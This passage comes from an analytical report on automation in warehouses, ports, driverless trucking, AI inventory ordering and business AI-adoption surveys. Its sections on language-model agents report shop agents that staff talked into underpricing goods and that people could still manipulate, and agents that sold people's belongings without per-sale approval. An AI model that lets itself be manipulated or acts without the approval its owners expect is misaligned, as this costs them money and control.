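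Amazon emphasizes the jobs that robots create, saying Shreveport needs 30% more maintenance and engineering employees because of them. But few warehouse workers have such jobs. At one warehouse with many robots, about 100 of 2,500 employees oversee them, according to Silicon Canals. If Shreveport had started with the same proportion, a 30% increase would add about 30 jobs for every 2,500 employees. The Times reported that Shreveport employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without the automation.

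Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, uses hundreds of robots. When asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, a senior manager there answered "Who knows?", according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

The robots have changed the work as well as the number of workers. IT之家 cites research in *ILR Review* that found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement. Workers lift and climb less when shelves come to them, but they repeat the same reach all day, often at a faster pace.

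### Logistics robots outside Amazon

Companies worldwide bought 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These robots made up 47% of all professional service robots sold, and most carry goods inside buildings. If sales kept growing 21% a year, they would double in a little over three and a half years, about twice as fast as sales of industrial robots.

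The IFR's earlier reports seem to show much slower growth. They gave nearly 113,000 sales for 2023 and 102,900 for 2024, which would mean sales rose only 4% from 2023 to 2025. But the IFR reported growth of 14% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, or 38% over the two years. These figures are consistent only if the IFR revised the older totals downwards, perhaps because a different group of companies reported each year. The growth rates are probably more reliable, since each should compare figures collected on the same basis.

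Amazon's robot fleet equals more than eight years of worldwide sales at the 2025 rate. Amazon builds its own robots, so the sales figures may leave most of them out.

### Automated container terminals

Gripping loads is easier at a container terminal than in a warehouse. Containers come in a few standard sizes with identical corner fittings, so a crane can grip each one the same way.

At a highly automated terminal, a crane on the quay lifts a container off the ship, usually while a person supervises from a control room and takes over for difficult moves. A driverless vehicle carries the container to the yard, where an automatic crane stacks it. Software called a terminal operating system assigns jobs and decides where each container goes. If a truck comes for the bottom container in a stack of five, the crane must first move the other four, so the software tries to put the containers that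 will leave first on top.

Timing vehicles to meet a quay crane is difficult. A crane that unloads 30 containers an hour needs a vehicle every two minutes. If a round trip to the yard takes ten minutes, the crane needs at least five vehicles, and one late vehicle can leave it idle. Human drivers can swap jobs or go around an obstruction without waiting for instructions. People still remove the locks and rods that hold containers together on the ship.

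Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, but few ports followed. The UN trade agency UNCTAD reported in its *Review of Maritime Transport* (2018) that 1% of the world's container terminals were fully automated and another 2% partly automated. The share is probably higher now, because China has since opened many more automated terminals. Automated terminals also tend to be large, so their share of container traffic is higher than their share of terminals.

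Automation has often cut ports' costs without making them more productive. *The Future of Automated Ports* (McKinsey, 2018) found that operating costs fell by 15% to 35%, but that productivity was 7% to 15% lower than at conventional terminals. *Container Port Automation* (International Transport Forum, 2021) also concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. *Port Infrastructure* (US Government Accountability Office, 2024) found that the effects varied from port to port.

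Some newer terminals do much better. The automated terminal at Qingdao, in eastern China, has reported unloading and loading a ship at about 60 containers per crane per hour. That is a record for one ship, so it is weak evidence of the terminal's usual speed, but it suggests that the earlier problems came partly from immature software.

Dockworkers have also limited automation through their contracts. On the US East and Gulf coasts, a contract that runs until September 2030 bans fully automated terminals and links some new semi-automated equipment to extra jobs. The West Coast union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and the most automated American terminals are in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

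Binder argues that companies would respond to a ban on robots by building in a neighbouring state. Port operators would find this harder, because ships need deep water and importers want to land their goods near customers. A union contract that covers a whole coast can therefore hold back automation for years, though it would affect total output less than a similar ban in factories.

### Trucks with no one driving

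Driverless trucks are far rarer on public roads than in mines. The leading American company, Aurora, started driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, on the 240 miles of motorway between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR. Aurora's newer trucks, built by a different manufacturer, are meant to run with nobody aboard.

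Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). That figure probably leaves out trips with a safety driver, because Aurora earned $2 million in the second quarter alone, which would pay for about a million miles at its target price of just over $2 a mile.

Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks and revenue at an annual rate of about $80 million by the end of 2026, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). At $2 a mile, that revenue would require about 40 million miles a year, or 200,000 per truck, roughly twice what a long-haul driver usually covers.

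Even if Aurora meets this target, its trucks will be a tiny part of American freight. The country has around 3 million tractor-trailers, so Aurora's 200 would be one in 15,000. American trucks move more than 30 million tons of goods a day. If each Aurora truck carried 20 tons between Dallas and Houston a little more than twice a day, the fleet would move about 9,000 tons, or 0.03% of that total.

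Production of driverless trucks could rise quickly. Aurora's partner Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks equipped per year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The freight company Hirschbach intends to add 500 of these trucks in 2027 and 2028, though its agreement with Aurora is a memorandum of understanding, not a firm order.

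Aurora wants to start moving customers to a subscription in 2027. They would buy and run the trucks themselves and pay Aurora at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system. American carriers spend about $1 a mile on drivers' pay and benefits, so the direct saving would be small. Longer driving hours matter more, because US rules let a driver drive for only 11 hours before a ten-hour break. A 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour therefore takes one driver about 27 hours, but a driverless truck could finish it in about 17 if it didn't need to stop.

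Aurora's competitors are further behind. Kodiak runs driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields and plans to start on motorways by the end of 2026. Volvo and its partners have begun an autonomous freight service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

Most driverless freight vehicles on China's public roads are small delivery vans. They drive fairly slowly between parcel depots and neighbourhoods, so mistakes are less dangerous than on a motorway. One manufacturer, Neolix, had delivered more than 10,000 by late 2025. If 10,000 vans each carried five one-tonne loads a day, they would move about 18 million tonnes a year, or 0.04% of China's road freight. Companies such as Pony.ai have been testing heavy-truck convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and the others follow without drivers.

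### Safety evidence and rules

Driverless trucks have not yet driven far enough to show whether they are safer than trucks driven by people. US government figures imply that large trucks are involved in about one fatal crash per 60 million miles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AGIBOT's robot, a company would need about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its trucks had a lower rate. At 40 million miles a year, that would take four and a half years.

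Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but 440,000 miles is too few even for those. An average large truck would be expected to have fewer than one police-reported crash over that distance, so a record with no such crashes would not be surprising.

Companies therefore rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the truck is safe enough to run without a driver. Kodiak said in September 2026 that its case for long-haul driving was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures how much of the argument Kodiak has finished, not how safe the truck is, and the last 7% could include the hardest problems.

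No US federal law bans driverless trucks, but some rules assume someone is in the cab. For example, a driver who stops on the side of a highway must put out warning triangles within ten minutes. In October 2025, regulators temporarily allowed Aurora to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

States decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads. Texas allows them, but a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation. California used to ban heavy autonomous vehicles. In August 2026, it gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test them, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The lawsuit matters well beyond California because companies that can't use the state's roads can't run driverless trucks from its ports to the rest of the country.

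### How much moves without a person

The table gives rough estimates for the main stages. They cover different places and years, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Stage | Share handled without a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying goods inside Amazon's warehouses | Perhaps most | Robots assist with about 75% of deliveries |
| Stowing and picking from Amazon's shelves | A few per cent at most | Trials in 2025, with wider use of Vulcan planned for 2027 |
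| Sorting Amazon's parcels | Up to about a third | Robin's busiest days in 2023, compared with about 16 million deliveries a day |
| Moving containers in ports | A few per cent or somewhat more | 3% of terminals at least partly automated in 2018 |
| US road freight | About 0.03% | Aurora's target for the end of 2026 |

These shares can't be multiplied to find how many parcels travel the whole way without a person involved, because the same goods may pass through several automated stages. The true number is probably close to zero, because people do most of the work between stages, such as loading a trailer, coupling it to a truck and unlocking a container from a ship. A company could automate every stage in the table and still need workers for these tasks.

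## AI in forecasting demand, ordering and scheduling

Some large online retailers let software order their stock. Alibaba uses a machine-learning program to restock more than 100,000 products, and randomised trials at Amazon found modest gains from a similar one. Agents built on language models can do more of a manager's job, such as setting prices and finding suppliers, but their results vary widely from run to run. Perhaps one company in ten lets AI make important supply decisions without a person's approval.

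### From forecast to delivery

A company that makes shampoo has to forecast its sales, decide how much spare stock to keep, order bottles and ingredients, schedule its filling lines and choose routes for its trucks. A bad forecast affects all the later decisions. If it is 10% too high, the company buys too many bottles, fills them on a shift it did not need and pays to store them.

Scheduling and routing are hard because they involve so many combinations. Ten batches with different scents can go through a filling line in about 3.6 million sequences. The sequence matters if the line needs two hours of cleaning between some scents and ten minutes between others. For decades, companies have used optimisation software to search for good schedules and truck routes, based on goals and costs that people supply.

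The standard rule for when to order more stock is just as old:

reorder point = μ + z × σ

Here μ is the average demand during the delivery time, σ is the standard deviation of that demand (how far it typically differs from the average), and z is a number the company chooses based on how cautious it wants to be. The second part, z × σ, is the safety stock.

Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles a week on average and delivery takes four weeks, so μ is 400. If σ is 50 and z is 1.65, the reorder point is 400 + 1.65 × 50 = 482.5. The shop should order when it has about 483 bottles left, counting any already on the way. If demand follows a bell curve, it will run out before the delivery arrives about one time in 20. To cut that risk to one in 100, the shop needs a z of 2.33 and a reorder point of about 517.

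A forecast that lowered σ to 40 would let the shop wait until it had 466 bottles left before reordering, with the original risk of running out. Even a perfect forecast would only lower the reorder point to 400. Lowering it further would require faster delivery.

### What learning changes

A traditional forecast predicts a product's sales from its own past sales. A neural network can learn from thousands of products and use prices, holidays, web page views and product descriptions. It can therefore estimate demand for a new shampoo from the sales of similar shampoos.

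Past sales understate demand whenever a product runs out. Suppose an online shop's page for a shampoo gets 1,000 views in a week, but the last bottle sells after 600 views. If those 600 views led to 30 sales, a rate of 5%, demand for the week was probably about 50 bottles. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used page views this way to correct Amazon's sales records.

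They then used reinforcement learning to choose the size of each order directly. The program replayed the corrected history week by week, placing its own orders, and received a score for each product:

score = p × min(D, I) − c × a

Here p is the selling price, D is demand, I is the stock available, c is the purchase cost and a is the number of units ordered. Training adjusted a neural network to raise the total score over many weeks, so the network could learn to incur a cost now for later sales. The method assumes that a retailer's orders don't affect what customers want or what competitors charge, since otherwise different orders would have changed the historical data.

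Alibaba found that learning works better when engineers build the old rules into it. In its system, which Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepStock*, the network chooses a target stock level, and simple arithmetic gives the order:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

A second rule ties the target to recent and forecast demand. In tests on past data, removing these two rules from the learning method raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10 percentage points and kept each unit in stock about six days longer.

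### Results from real orders

*Deep Inventory Management* reports a trial in which Amazon randomly assigned products to either the learned program or its existing ordering rule. A follow-up, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), describes two more randomised trials at "a large e-retailer", evidently Amazon. For these trials, the researchers trained the program to allow for late or partial deliveries from suppliers. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a simpler system that advises shop managers.

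| Trial | Compared with | Stock held | Sales or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10,000 products for 26 weeks | Existing rule | Down about 12% | No clear change in revenue |
| Follow-up, first new trial | Existing rule | Up 11.1% | Sales up 3.4% |
| Follow-up, second new trial | Existing rule | Up 3.3% | Sales up 1.8% |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | Simulation of its older software | Each unit held one or two days less | No clear change in stockouts |
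| Convenience stores | Stores without the system | No increase needed | Service level up 2.9% |

The live trials showed small gains, much smaller than simulations had suggested. On past data, the program in the follow-up scored 18% higher than a standard rule. In the live trials, it scored only 2.7% to 3.5% higher than Amazon's real rule, probably in part because that rule was better than the simulated one.

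Alibaba expects to reduce its stock by 350 million yuan, assuming a total of 5 billion yuan, and to save about 13 million yuan (a little under $2 million) a year in financing costs. In an earlier pilot, the time each unit spent in stock fell by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with obvious problems, and some of those might have improved anyway.

American businesses hold roughly $2.7 trillion of inventory. If they all cut it by 12%, they would free about $320 billion of capital, but only once. That is less than 1% of the value of the country's fixed assets, so it would barely change the doubling times in Binder's calculation.

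Improving these programs also takes time, no matter how quickly an AI can design them. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), which describes Amazon's experiments, explains that a new buying policy takes weeks to affect revenue because suppliers have to ship the goods and customers have to buy them.

### When people overrule the software

Checking every order by hand can make results worse. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that has more than 59,000 vending machines. Workers who could freely change the AI's restocking decisions cut stock by 1.95%, but sales fell 1.19%. Workers who could only reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine cut stock by 1.28% without losing sales, because the limit made them choose their changes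 more carefully.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* found that merchants at a car-parts retailer lowered profitability by 5.77% on average when they overrode the software. However, their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the software had little history to learn from.

People can also know about costs that the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that managers at five shops regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The automated system did not account for the work of unpacking and shelving the goods. But engineers can add such a cost to the program once they know about it.

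### Language models play the beer game

Researchers have begun testing language models as supply-chain managers because, unlike ordering programs, they can read an email about a strike or negotiate with a supplier. Many use the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much beer to order, and a factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and every firm pays for leftover stock and unfilled orders.

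People usually play the game badly. A retailer that is ten cases short might order ten extra, see the same shortage a week later because nothing has arrived, and order ten more. The wholesaler then sees a jump of 20 cases and overreacts too. By the time the orders reach the factory, a small change in demand has become a large swing in orders. This amplification is known as the bullwhip effect.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four roles. Customers bought four cases a week at first and later bought eight. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. The last column shows the standard deviation of the cost as a percentage of the average cost.

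| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any extra training, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than those of teams of university students, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. With a spending limit and some shared information, the best set-up's costs were 80% lower. But after an average game, GPT-5 mini's costs could more than double in the next, even with exactly the same customers.

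The variation came from the models' own decisions, since orders still diverged when customers bought exactly four cases every week. The differences grew towards the factory. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers didn't help, because the models kept making the same kinds of mistakes, such as failing to count beer already on the way. A spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, mainly by preventing panic orders.

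Extra training with reinforcement learning worked best, but it pooled the experience of all four firms. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, orders varied only slightly less and some were still extreme. This matters because real mines, steel mills and carmakers seldom share their costs with each other.

These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones may not do better. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, a company's account of its own test, describes a game directed by Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate agent for each decision. Over 32 weeks, the AI chain's costs were 2.6 times those of human teams, and its worst factory order was ten times real demand.

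Letting the agents talk to each other may help. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which agents that negotiated produced smaller swings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold people's belongings on the company's messaging platform without asking the owners to approve each sale. A year-long steel supply contract would be a much harder test, since the parties have to agree on quality, delivery dates and what happens if one of them fails.

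### Vending machines, shops and a café

Students are easy to beat in a game that people are known to play badly. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with an ordinary ordering rule instead. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock three days ahead and paid 35 yuan each time it sent someone to a machine.

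| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 34,000 |
| Ordinary ordering rule | 211,000 (one run) | About 2,000, in a separate check |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 17,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 27,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42,000 |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. It used roughly $240 of computing per run and earned about $14,000 more than the rule. The margin might be smaller with real machines, because the researchers had to assume how customers respond to prices.

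Many of the other agents' failures were basic. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid for a visit to add four items to a machine. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more stock than it had, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but its machines were empty a quarter of the time. The agents also showed little sign of improving with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, profits grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on.

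AI-run shops in the real world have also gone from losses to uneven success. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. With newer models and better tools, the project grew to three cities, and Anthropic reports that weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. The agent still had legal problems, and people could still manipulate it.

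Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead AI agent at each business delegates purchasing, logistics and customer messages to other agents, and that one agent hired a barista after interviewing applicants by phone. People still stock the shelves and make the coffee.

The agents at both businesses have made some strange purchases. The San Francisco agent ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Staff put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. An ordinary stock rule would not have bought the eggs, because it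 only reorders products that a person has already chosen.

These agents come closer to directing a business than Alibaba's program does, because they also decide what to sell and whom to hire. But the businesses are tiny, and their owners can tolerate mistakes.

### How many companies let AI decide

In a Gartner survey cited in McDaniel's *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* (2026), eight in ten executives expected "autonomous business" to become dominant by 2030. The consultancy Accenture found that 66% of companies plan to make their supply chains more autonomous within a decade and about 40% want systems to handle most operational decisions, according to MHL News' *How to Create Autonomous Supply Chains*.

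Reported use is much lower. Blue Yonder, which sells planning software, found that 45% of companies used machine learning and predictive AI but only 8% used agentic AI, systems that carry out several steps by themselves (IT Supply Chain's *Fewer Supply Chain Leaders Say Their Organisations Are Ready for the Future*). Some of that 8% may still require approval for each action. EY's *The Future of Intelligent Manufacturing* reports that 28% of companies have a "low-human-touch" supply chain, but that phrase could cover ordinary automatic reordering.

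The most direct survey question comes from another software vendor, RELEX Solutions, whose *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 10% of supply-chain leaders are trusting AI with critical decisions without human review. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* reports on the same survey of 514 leaders but says that 10% *would* trust AI to make fully independent decisions. If that is closer to what the survey asked, the share that already does so could be lower. More than half of the leaders preferred to have AI recommend and people decide.

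Records of actual orders would be better evidence than surveys, but companies seldom publish them. Alibaba's program covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, so software does handle routine restocking on a large scale. A company could do the same and still belong to the 90% in RELEX's survey, because few people would call a single shampoo order a critical decision. *Replenishment & Allocation*, a page from another vendor, SymphonyAI, describes a compromise in which orders that pass set checks go out automatically and risky ones go to a person.

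### What keeps people in charge

Bad data can make even a very good ordering program fail. Suppose the records show 12 bottles of shampoo on a shelf, but thieves have taken them all. Sales drop to zero, so the program forecasts no demand and never reorders. A person walking past would see the empty shelf, and cameras could detect it too if the shop bought them and connected them to the ordering system.

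Rare events are harder to forecast, because a program that learns from history has few examples of a closed port or a strike at the only supplier. Very fast growth would cause a similar problem. In an economy that doubled every year, a program trained on the previous two years would order far too little unless it learned to project the growth. Language models may eventually do better, since they can read the news and reason about situations they have not seen, but their judgment can be very inconsistent, as the beer game shows.

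Dealings between companies create other obstacles. Good planning needs information from suppliers and customers, who may not want to share it. Duke Fuqua's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt* names privacy and control over data as risks of more autonomous supply chains. Prices and minimum quantities also depend on contracts that people negotiated, sometimes years earlier.

An order is also a contract, and in most US states an agreement between two companies' software can bind both companies even if nobody reviewed it. A mistaken order for steel could cost a carmaker millions, far more than a shop would lose on a mistaken order for candles. A spending limit like the one in the beer game would cap the loss, but a person would still have to approve the largest orders.

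## What business surveys and productivity studies show

A quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026, but mostly for office work. Its effect on national productivity and employment is still hard to detect. Economists have found clearer effects from ordinary industrial robots, which raised productivity by a fraction of a percentage point a year and eliminated some workers' jobs.

### How many manufacturers use AI

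Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they have recently used AI. At the start of November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied.

Manufacturers and transport companies are well behind businesses as a whole in using AI. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that in a more detailed survey from November 2025 to February 2026, roughly 12% of manufacturers and under 10% of transport companies used AI, at a time when about 18% of all businesses did. If manufacturers have kept pace with other businesses since then, about 17% of them now use it. The paper gives no figure for mining, where the share of companies using AI would be less informative anyway because a few large companies dig much of the ore.

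Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. China's industry ministry said in early 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers above a minimum size used it. The Chinese figure leaves out small firms, so comparing it with US figures that include them would overstate China's lead. Among larger American manufacturers, the share was 28.8% in early 2026, according to *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (Kronenberg, 2026).

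Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade association, reports that 51% of manufacturers use AI in their operations (*AI’s Rising Power in Manufacturing Spurs Call for Smarter AI Policy Solutions*). More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of whom said their firms used AI. A later revision raised this to 78%, according to Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*.

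| Who was counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US transport companies, early 2026 | Under 10% | Garcia Luna |
| US manufacturers, early 2026 | About 12% | Garcia Luna |
| EU businesses with ten or more employees, 2025 | 20% | Eurostat |
| All US employers, November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers, early 2026 | Over 30% | Industry ministry |
| Manufacturers in a trade association's survey | 51% | NAM |
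| Firms in four rich countries | 78% | Orrell |

Much of the gap comes from firm size. The Census Bureau gives every business equal weight, so a ten-person machine shop counts as much as a carmaker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports in its abstract that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Only about one business in ten answered that survey, so these figures could be too high or too low if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

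### An email counts as much as a production line

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks whether the business uses AI in any function. The older wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Under the new wording, a steel mill that uses a chatbot only to edit sales emails counts the same as one where AI controls the furnace.

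The change in the survey question raised the rate for all businesses from about 10% to over 17%, and raised the rate for manufacturers proportionally more. Kronenberg's figures suggest that a little over 4% of manufacturers used AI to produce goods in 2025, about a third of the share that reported any AI use a few months later. His claim that adoption has quadrupled since 2023 greatly overstates the growth because it compares answers to the old and new questions.

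*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among businesses using AI, 52% said they used it for sales and marketing and 45% for strategy. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. NAM's 51% figure is not a good measure of AI running production, because NAM's president counts machine vision and robotics as AI-driven technologies, and factories have used both for decades.

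In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again because of a presidential order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have had little effect on the overall share of yes answers, which went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The question's new examples may matter more for industry, because they include computer vision for quality control and AI-powered forecasting. A manufacturer that has inspected parts with cameras for years might now answer yes for the first time.

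### Jobs and productivity so far

Few businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, of businesses using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said it had increased their workforce over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. The percentages were almost the same two years earlier, but the share of businesses using AI has since risen from 5% to 18%. The share of all businesses cutting jobs because of AI has therefore nearly tripled, from 0.13% (2.6% of 5%) to 0.36% (2.0% of 18%).

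Businesses that used AI were more likely to have replaced existing software or equipment with it (about 16%) than to have replaced a task that an employee used to do (10%), according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

The AI boom has created a lot of physical work. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimate that employment in construction linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The two numbers are not comparable, because the layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never filled. But the numbers fit Binder's expectation that the early stages of an investment boom would draw people into physical work.

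Executives in the revised international survey estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over three years. That adds up to about 0.6%, close to the productivity gain that Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. The comparison is loose, because the survey figures are executives' guesses and Acemoglu's formula uses a different measure of productivity. In the survey's earlier version, nine in ten had reported no effect. In the revised version, executives expect AI to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. That would be a substantial improvement for a rich economy, but at that rate AI alone would take more than a century to double output per worker.

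National statistics show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that most of the recent pickup in US productivity began before generative AI spread. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no drop in job advertisements at firms or in industries that used more AI, though the totals could hide a fall in a few occupations.

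American manufacturing employs fewer than 13 million people, down from a peak of 19.5 million in 1979. Output per hour grew quickly until about 2010 and has hardly grown since, although factories kept buying robots. In NAM's *Q2 2026 Manufacturers' Outlook Survey* (2026), manufacturers expected to raise production by 3.0% over the next year, full-time employment by 1.0% and capital investment by only 1.8%. If their production and employment forecasts are right, output per worker will rise about 2%, a pace that would double it in 35 years. An industrial explosion would need machine makers to grow very fast without more labour, and in November 2026 American makers of metal products, computers and electronics were still adding jobs.

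### What robots did

Data on robots go back further than data on AI, but the effect of robots is hard to isolate because growing companies buy more of them. In a simple comparison, growth that would have happened anyway might appear to be caused by the robots.

*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compares industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from that of strong sales, Graetz and Michaels used the kinds of jobs each industry had in 1980 to predict how useful robots would later be to it. An industry with many welders in 1980, for example, had more use for robots regardless of its sales. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, with no clear fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours shrank.

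Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found more harm in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and predicted each area's robot use from robot use in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so robots had eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs. That is a serious loss for the areas affected, but well under 1% of national employment.

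Studies of individual companies often find that robots increase employment. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people. A French study by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo helps explain how employment can rise at these companies but fall across an industry. The companies that adopted robots grew, but they took business from competitors, which cut jobs. When robot adoption in an industry rose by 20 percentage points, the industry's total employment fell by about 3%.

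The effects may have been harsher in China. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang found in *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022) that exposure to robots reduced Chinese workers' employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours.

These studies cover conventional robots that people had to program, install and repair. They show that automation pays, but they can't show how fast output would grow if machines did that work too. Robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which alone would have taken about 190 years to double it.

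### Worse before better

The best study of AI in factories, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that productivity fell at first when factories adopted it. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, and looked at AI with industrial uses rather than chatbots. Factories that adopted it bought more robots and cut workers, but also accumulated half-finished goods, a sign that production was not running smoothly.

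In a simple comparison, AI adoption lowered productivity by 1.33 percentage points. After a statistical correction for which firms choose to adopt AI, the loss was around 60 points. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. A 60-point loss is too large to take as typical, since few owners would keep a system that more than halved output. Corrections of this kind can mostly reflect a minority of factories that were unusually poorly placed to adopt AI.

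Older factories lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets, when they adopted AI. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, though this comparison includes only factories that survived. Economists call this dip and later rise in performance a J-curve.

European evidence is more positive. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms, using AI adoption at similar American firms to separate AI's effect from the firms' own strengths. AI raised output per worker by about 4% on average without reducing employment in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit. The sample covered all kinds of business, so it included many firms that could adopt AI without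 rebuilding a production line.

### Why factories change slowly

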